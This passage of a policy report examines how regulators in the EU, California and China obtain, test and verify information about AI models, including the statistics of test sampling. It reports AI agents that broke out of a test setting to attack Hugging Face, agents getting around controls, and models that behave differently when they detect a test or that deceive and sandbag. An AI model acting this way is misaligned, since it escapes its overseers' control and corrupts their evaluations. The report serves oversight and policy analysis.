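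The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association of smaller technology firms, pointed out that one of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. This is the stronger argument for a duty to report, since it is hard to see why running a test should exempt a developer from its duties for a released model. The exemption would have been a much better defence if only unreleased models had taken part, and developers usually run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release.

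Whether an incident is serious is just as disputable. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in may not qualify if little is stolen and nothing is damaged. OpenAI's agents had also used RubyGems, a platform for sharing code, to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on this. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. Another spokesman called on developers to put their affairs in order, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the reporting rule.

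Clearer rules would help more than tougher penalties, because a developer can defend not reporting an incident as long as the law does not specify what level of harm must be reported. But clearer rules would not solve the whole problem. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were not the only ones with incidents.

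### What developers file in California

Reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for coordinating wildfire and earthquake response. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. In urgent cases, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report incidents.

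These deadlines are clearer than the EU's "without undue delay", but California's definition of an incident is narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model or the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but SB 53 limits that term to the mass casualties and billion-dollar damage that safety frameworks must address.

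The break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, fits none of these categories. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents certainly got around controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, and the definition excludes such behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have owed California no incident report under SB 53.

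A second filing duty could have given the state more information. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The duty covers unreleased models, which the EU's exemption for testing may leave out. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so a company that believes its test environments are secure will report that they are, as Anthropic might have done in good faith before it searched its records.

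The number of reports and summaries filed so far is unconfirmed. SB 53 exempts these documents from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first annual report, with anonymous and combined figures, no earlier than 1 January 2027. It is also unconfirmed whether or when OpenAI and Anthropic reported the July incidents to the state.

Even the annual report will be difficult to interpret. A low number could mean that few incidents occurred, that developers missed some, or that the definition excluded most of them. Comparing the report with the incidents that companies disclosed publicly in 2026 would help to distinguish these explanations, if the anonymous figures are detailed enough to match to those incidents.

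### Checking whether an answer is true

A regulator has to decide how far to trust a developer's answers, because one developer's account can leave out a lot. After the July break-in, Hugging Face published a detailed technical report, while OpenAI initially released seven bullet points, according to the headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

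Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so an investigator could compare its record with OpenAI's. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance therefore exaggerated a little when it complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. But the comparison is possible only because the agents attacked a capable technology company that kept good logs. If they had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, the AI Office would have had only OpenAI's account.

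SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General could seek the full text during an investigation, but an outside researcher who might spot a false statement sees only the public version. The AI Office has better access to information from signatories of the Code, who have committed to giving it their model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

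The AI Office can check some answers to the August safety letters more easily than others. It can ask an outside evaluator how much access the developer gave. It has a much harder time confirming from Brussels that a company in California would stop a thief from copying a model. An accurate description of security measures could still miss the kind of mistake that connected Anthropic's test environments to the internet.

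### Complaints and whistleblowers

People who work with a model, or for its developer, can tell a regulator what the developer leaves out of its official answers. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Mondaq notes that a complaint does not establish a breach but can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry and send a request under Article 91. These companies would quickly notice missing documentation because they need it for their own products. They are much less likely to know about a failed safety test, and may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

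Employees know more than outsiders about a developer's models, but they risk retaliation if they report a breach. The AI Office has run a confidential whistleblower channel since November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 EU law has protected people from retaliation at work for reporting breaches of the AI Act. But many of the engineers who could report on the largest models work in the United States under American contracts, where a European ban on dismissing them would be hard to enforce.

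California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not reports to the AI Office. An engineer in San Francisco who discovers that her employer gave the European Commission a misleading answer is therefore safer reporting it to California's Attorney General, even though the Commission is the body that could fine the company for it.

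## Testing against a pass mark set by the state: China's filing system

A developer that answers the AI Office slowly can keep selling its model in the meantime. In China, delay hurts the developer, because a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The filing includes a test with a numerical pass mark.

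### From self-assessment to filing number

China's Interim Measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The rules define neither criterion. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice the requirement covers every AI service open to the public, including foreign ones. Tools used only by a company's own staff generally fall outside it, according to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

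A company that developed or fine-tuned its model, or runs its own copy of one, needs a full filing. If its app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, a lighter registration with the CAC's local office is enough.

For a full filing, the company tests its own model or hires an outside agency to test it. Under the 2024 standard, it reports a result for each requirement and explains any failure. If it did the work in-house, the legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review must all sign the report. The company submits the report to the local office with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its user agreement and the rules its staff used to label the training data.

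The public knows least about what happens next. Officials at the local office consult repeatedly with the company and run tests, although Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for this stage. CAC officials also question the models themselves on politically sensitive subjects, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*

Once the national CAC accepts the filing, the service gets a number, which the company must display in the app along with the name of the model. Some app stores reject new apps that lack a registration number. Enforcement is easy for these stores because they only have to check a number rather than judge a model.

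A filing covers a particular service, so a company may have to amend it when the service changes. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### The pass marks

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published the first set of pass marks in February 2024, in a document called TC260-003. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same marks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the earlier text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the later one as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

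| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover violations of other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

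The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 in a bank of 2,000.

The third test, in the last row of the table, prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses every question. Such a model would produce hardly any prohibited content and could easily pass the first test, but it would fail the third, whose questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. The developer therefore has to teach the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than teaching it to avoid them.

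The 2024 document required three checks of 1,000 questions each, one by people, one by keyword search and one by classification models (programs that sort text into categories). The 2025 standard combines the two automated checks and requires a score of at least 90% on both the human check and the combined one. Human reviewers must also check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% of them free of illegal or "unhealthy" content.

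It is less clear how binding these numbers are. The 2025 standard is officially a recommendation, and its refusal percentages are in an appendix marked "for reference", though Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the benchmark in practice. Under the 2024 text, a company that missed a mark could report partial compliance and describe how it planned to meet the remaining requirements. Neither text says that a score of 89% means rejection.

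### What a score of 90% establishes

A sample of 1,000 questions measures a model's true rate of acceptable answers only approximately. Suppose a model would answer 89% of all such questions acceptably. On average it would get 890 out of 1,000 right, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 10

The pass mark of 900 is only one standard deviation above 890, so the model passes about one time in six. By the same calculation, a model with a true rate of 91% fails about one time in eight, one at 88% passes 3% of the time, and one at 92% passes 99% of the time. The test therefore separates good models from bad ones quite well, but it is unreliable within about a percentage point of the mark.

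Requiring two checks makes the test stricter. If the checks had no questions in common, an 89% model would pass both about 3% of the time, but a 91% model would fail at least one 23% of the time. With a bank of 2,000 questions the two samples will overlap, so the real figures lie between these and those for a single check.

A developer can also retry, because the 2024 text sets no limit on how often a company may run its own test. An 89% model that takes the single check four times, with fresh questions each time, has a better than even chance of passing at least once. Increasing the sample to 10,000 questions would largely solve this, since the same model would pass less than once in a thousand attempts, but someone would have to read all the answers.

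The choice of questions is a bigger problem than sampling error. The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users might ask, but in the self-assessment the developer writes them. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, and the test method does not require new questions for the final check. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the questions. The officials' own tests help guard against this, provided companies cannot predict the questions.

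An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on terrorism, a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%. The refusal test might also miss this, because its bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each risk. A model that answered all 20 instead of refusing could still refuse 96% of the total.

Test results also depend on whether the tester sees the model's raw output or filtered answers. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that companies add software that replaces a chatbot's answers in real time. The standard defines model-generated content as unprocessed output, so such a filter should not help in the self-assessment. But an official who types questions into the finished app sees the filtered answers, so a good result there shows little about the underlying model.

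### Filings, regional differences and takedowns

The number of filings has grown quickly. The latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). For earlier periods, the table uses MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Sabio's guide and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Where these sources give only a total or only an increase, the other figure is calculated.

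| Period | Services newly filed | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 |

In the autumn of 2026, the CAC was completing more than two filings a day, including weekends. By the end of October, another 955 applications had gone through the lighter registration. ABC Color points out that these figures count services, not models or companies.

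The CAC publishes the services it accepts, but the number it rejects and the time a filing takes are unconfirmed. Without the number of rejections, 1,245 filings could mean that the test is easy, that companies prepare well, or that officials keep returning weak applications until they pass.

Filings are concentrated in a few places. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city had over 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) gives a similar figure for Shanghai in August, though it may include lighter registrations. This concentration reflects where AI companies are based and is not evidence of how strict each office is. Local offices do have room to differ, since no published procedure governs their consultations. Some local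 governments also have an interest in approvals. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

A company that launches without filing risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against misuse of AI, whose initial targets included unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that by June, platforms directed by Shanghai's office had removed more than 820,000 pieces of content and 2,700 AI agents and had acted against 1,400 accounts. These totals include other offences, such as unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, so they are not a count of unfiled services. Penalties nationwide have mostly been for unsafe content and missing filings. The size of any fines for failing to file is unconfirmed.

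### Political content and frontier risks

Much of the testing concerns politics. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, asked the same questions in Chinese from accounts located in New York, all kept strictly to government positions on China's political system and territorial claims. This suggests that the system as a whole achieves what its designers mainly wanted. It doesn't prove that the filing test works, because developers also face penalties for prohibited answers after release.

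China's tests barely cover the dangers that concern legislators in Brussels and Sacramento. The 2024 document told developers to watch for models that can deceive humans, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these. None of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An examiner could perhaps count a nerve gas recipe as endangering national security, but a developer could meet that category's minimum with 50 questions on other subjects.

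The CAC and two other agencies have issued opinions on AI agents instructing regulators to use filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing assessments could be extended to severe risks. The administrative process already exists, but the CAC would need very different tests, since a question bank cannot show whether an agent would break out of its test environment.

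### Does the number do the work?

China's experience is good evidence that a regulator can run pre-release testing on a large scale. The developer does most of the testing, and the local office handles the first review. A company cannot launch legally until the CAC accepts its filing, so it gains nothing by staying silent. This approach does not require a particular political system, since medicines regulators in democracies also make companies prove their case before they sell anything.

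It is weaker evidence that the numerical threshold decides the outcome. In the same 2024 report, the *Wall Street Journal* found that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum. Woo later described a 2,000-question test in the same newspaper. The two figures may refer to different stages, or officials may have relaxed their demands. Either way, reading the standard may not tell a company what its local office will ask for.

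The unpublished consultations suggest that officials use discretion, because if reaching the 90% mark were enough to pass, they would have little to discuss with a company that had reached it. The specialised agencies that now help companies pass are weaker evidence, since people also pay for help with exams that have clear rules. Discretion lets the government adjust how strict the system is without changing the pass mark, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as alternating between control and growth.

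The CAC also has an easier measurement problem than the AI Office. An official can read a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square and judge it within a minute. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires specialist knowledge, and the tester has to draw out the best the model can do. A 90% pass mark would make no sense for that kind of test, because a single correct answer might be enough to cause a disaster. CSET doubts that even China's regulators can enforce the stricter measures in their standard while companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

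Other governments could therefore copy the requirement to test before launch more easily than the test itself. They would also have to give reasons that a court would accept, and a clear number would help them most there. The Chinese record cannot show how much a number helps with this until the CAC publishes the scores of the services it rejected, which would reveal whether any had reached 90%.

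## Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities

To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, testers need a simulated network, specialists who understand such attacks, and access to the model. The AI Office can demand access, while the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, depend on the developer's consent.

### What Article 92 allows

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if the documents and answers it already has are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Commission's scientific panel that a model poses a concrete risk. The words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office could start such an investigation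 without an alert, and it would not first have to find the developer's answers insufficient.

Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A developer that then refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusals, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

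Article 92 mentions access to source code and to the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send it questions. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let the Commission ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), access to the servers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. An evaluator with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would show what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

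The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, since the developer could otherwise learn the questions and prepare its next model for them. It can set a minimum connection speed, which matters when a test needs hundreds of runs.

It can appoint outside experts to do the work, through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers or staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

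The panel has 60 members who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Member states had insisted on national quotas, which reserved 80% of the seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert, and wanted people with direct experience of testing the most advanced models. The Commission appears to have found some people with this experience, since the list of members in CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. But such experience could count against a member in a particular case if their organisation has recently worked for the developer involved.

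### Has the AI Office used this power?

No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026. According to ECO, Commissioner Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that information requests always come first. The AI Board met nine days later. Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no consultation about an evaluation, though it might omit confidential items. It is also unconfirmed whether the scientific panel has issued a qualified alert. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports only that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in sending its requests for information.

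Those requests could still lead to an evaluation, which Mondaq describes as the next step when a developer's information is insufficient. Uuk's newsletter says the November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also dealt with reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can describe its monitoring in a letter, but the AI Office would probably need to test the model to find out how well the monitoring works.

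The AI Office may also have to wait until a model is on the market, because the Act exempts earlier testing. But the July regulation allows urgent orders to keep a model off the market, so the Commission seems to want some power before release. The courts would have to decide how far that power extends.

### Testing by agreement

State testing institutes can often examine a model before launch, when the developer can still change it easily. The table compares their position with the AI Office's. A dash marks information that is unconfirmed.

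| | AI Office under Article 92 | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | The AI Office, within the purposes set by the Act | Needs the developer's consent; division of the decisions – |
| Time available | The Commission sets the deadline for giving access | – |
| Access | Up to employee level, including weights and source code | UK AISI has tested without safeguards; CAISI's access – |
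| Publication | Must protect business secrets | UK AISI publishes some results; any veto by developers – |
| Response to a bad result | Can request changes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine | Can inform the developer, the government or the public |

An institute that gets a few days with a model will find less than one that gets a month. If the developer can delay publication of the results, the public may hear about a danger only after the model's release. Outsiders who cannot see the terms of the agreements between institutes and developers cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects a safe model or a short test.

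It is unconfirmed whether a bad result from either institute has ever delayed or stopped a release. In the best-known restriction of 2026, Anthropic itself chose to give its Mythos model only to selected organisations.

Under voluntary testing, a developer may show testers more because they cannot fine it, as the EU can. But the developer can also stop cooperating at any time. UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, but it did not receive the latest version, Mythos 5.1, according to a person quoted in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, via Business Standard, 2026).

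### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, under its Project Glasswing programme. UK AISI also received access, as diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reports, and published test results that month.

EU bodies had no access to the model and, until August, no power to demand it. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without result, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman avoided saying whether it had asked for access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative.

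In late May, after EU officials met Anthropic's managers in San Francisco, the company offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA would join Project Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence. The two sides still had to agree on the conditions, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, although Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* treated the deal as settled. The White House then restricted foreign access to the model, which complicated the talks further.

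ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA was not given Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

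Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Virkkunen as saying in June that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. ENISA got access five weeks after that change, and the Commission still credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission may have had good reasons not to order access. An order could have required Anthropic to do what the US government had restricted, and the company could have argued that a model available only to selected partners was not on the EU market.

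ENISA's access also does not replace an evaluation by the AI Office. Glasswing allows its members to share their findings with regulators, so ENISA could probably pass on what it learns. But Glasswing is meant for finding and repairing software flaws, and ENISA might discover hundreds of them in European software without learning whether Anthropic assessed its model's risks properly.

### Choices that affect the result

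A regulator that gets access to a model must first decide whether to test it with the developer's safeguards on. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results showing that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company with valuable research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the models worked without the usual safeguards, and no human team defended the network.

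The AI Office would need to test a model both with and without its safeguards. To judge how dangerous the model is, it would need to remove the safeguards and see what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around its filters. It could then judge whether the developer's protections work by testing what an ordinary customer can get from the model with the safeguards on.

UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original security research that it had not seen before, which suggested they had further abilities. This is a reasonable view of the models' skills, but it does not mean they would have succeeded against a real company, whose staff might have noticed the attack and shut it down.

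The effort put into a test can affect the result as much as the model's safeguards do. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to finish, so a tester with a five-hour limit would have recorded a failure. Better tools, clearer instructions or extra training can also bring out abilities that a quick test misses. A developer that wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to stop early. The Act's "state of the art" standard does not specify how many hours or attempts a test needs, and a developer accused of testing too little would surely dispute any number a regulator chose.

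Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. If the next model solves it too, the institute will learn little about whether that model is more dangerous. A regulator that wrote such a test into a rule might have to replace the test before the rule took effect.

Testing is also risky. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of AI agents in 2026 included independent evaluators. If the AI Office tests a model without safeguards, it has to make sure its own tests do not cause another incident.

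### How much ten runs can show

The same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so testers repeat the task and count the successes. UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later round gave 6 of 10. Ten runs per round are too few to establish that the success rate had doubled.

The table gives the 95% confidence interval for several results. Each interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

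| Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap widely. If the true success rate had been 45% in both rounds, the counts would still have differed by three or more about a quarter of the time. The two counts are therefore weak evidence that Mythos improved between the rounds, though it may well have. The same percentages from 100 runs per round would have been strong evidence.

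This matters when a legal consequence depends on the result. Suppose a rule treated a model as dangerous if it succeeded in at least five of ten runs. Mythos would have been below the limit in April and above it later. A model with a true success rate of 45% would be classified as dangerous about half the time, by chance.

A limit of 50% would also be far too high for many dangers, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. For a serious attack, a regulator might therefore want a model that never succeeds, but that is difficult to establish. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten runs about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs with no successes. At five hours each, these would take two months to run one after another. Running them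 all at once would require a lot of computing power and many copies of the simulated network.

Repeating a test cannot correct for the test being too easy or too unrealistic. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than succeeding at a dangerous task is of capability.

### From a test result to proof of a breach

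The AI Act requires a model's developer to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks, but it doesn't prohibit the model from being able to attack a network. If the AI Office discovered a dangerous ability, it would still have to show that the developer should have found the ability or had inadequate safeguards against it.

A developer could say in its defence that nobody knew how to draw out the ability when the model was released, and that the speed of progress had surprised even UK AISI. It could also argue that the regulator tested a different version. For example, if ENISA found a problem in Mythos 5, Anthropic could answer that Mythos 5.1 no longer had it, and ENISA would be unable to check.

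The AI Office may also have to reveal part of its test. Under the July regulation, a company that receives preliminary findings can see the documents they cite, except for confidential passages, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. This is fair, because a company can't answer a test result without knowing how the AI Office obtained it. But if the company learns how the test works, the AI Office may not be able to rely on it again.

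Capability tests are more useful in an enforcement case when they contradict a specific claim by the developer. If a developer told the AI Office that its model could not complete a certain attack, and the model then completed it under the same conditions, the AI Office would have good evidence that the claim was false or careless. It would not need to persuade a court that a particular level of danger is unacceptable.

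### Relying on outside evaluators and developers' reports

The AI Office, whose safety unit had just over 40 people in mid-2026, will have to rely mostly on tests by others. Developers of the most capable models must use outside experts, Virkkunen told reporters. The AI Office therefore wants to score these evaluators on their skill and independence from developers, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a first proposal in July 2026. The Commission published its report on the discussion in October, warning that its views might still change.

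Finding evaluators who are both qualified and independent may be hard. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. The obvious way to gain experience is to work for developers, but that work makes an evaluator less independent. The AI Office could exclude everyone with recent developer contracts and have few experts left, or accept some of them and face complaints of bias.

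The European Commission is also considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asked experts how long such evaluators should stay, what they should see, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings. The AI Office planned to discuss the answers in January 2027. Embedding would give outsiders much more direct access to evidence than a week of querying a model through an interface. But evaluators who depend on the developer's goodwill to continue their work may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

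For most models, the AI Office will have only the developer's own test report. To check it, an official needs to know which version the developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, what tools and time the model had, and how many runs the developer made, including any it left out of the report. With the full records of those runs, a specialist can read a random sample and judge whether the developer scored them correctly. These checks require skill and the developer's cooperation but little computing power, and they can reveal a short time limit or signs of selective reporting.

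The AI Office cannot learn from the records what a better test would have shown. To find out, it has to run the model in its own test environment, with people who know how to draw out the ability being tested. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

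The AI Office could also repeat a small part of a test. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 2% of runs, and the AI Office repeats the task 50 times under the same conditions. If the reported rate is accurate, the AI Office should see about one success. Five or more would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, so that result would justify a full evaluation. But if the true rate were 4%, the expected number of successes would be only two, and the AI Office could not reliably tell from 50 runs that the developer had reported half the real figure.

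## Holding developers to safety thresholds they wrote themselves

Under SB 53, California holds each large AI developer to its own published safety framework rather than testing models itself. The state's job is to catch companies that break their own rules or mislead people about them. This ought to be easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities, since a prosecutor can start from a public document. But enforcement depends heavily on how the company worded that document, as the first public complaint under the law showed in February 2026.

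### What a developer must write and publish

SB 53 requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to publish a safety framework, even if they have only begun to train a model that large. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The central ones are the developer's thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards for those models, and its review of both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also deal with the theft of unreleased models and with models that get around the company's oversight.

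The law sets no minimum on any of these subjects. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses them.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card, the technical report developers usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company promised with what it reports having done, though they see only summaries.

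SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Its civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold faces no fine under the act if it misleads people or fails to publish the basic facts the act requires.

SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety thresholds, which an analyst for the California Legislature described as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after his veto. The report's motto was "trust but verify", but SB 53 provides limited means of verification.

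How much the state can enforce depends on how specific the company's commitments are. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that completes a named simulated attack in more than 10% of 300 runs. An investigator with the records of those runs could probably determine within a week whether the developer kept its promise. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards for models with significant cyber capabilities", the investigator has to argue with the company's specialists about what counts as significant and appropriate.

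### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI considered the model capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if someone automated its use or ran it at scale.

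*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards in case models with this rating deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, the company had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

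The company also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

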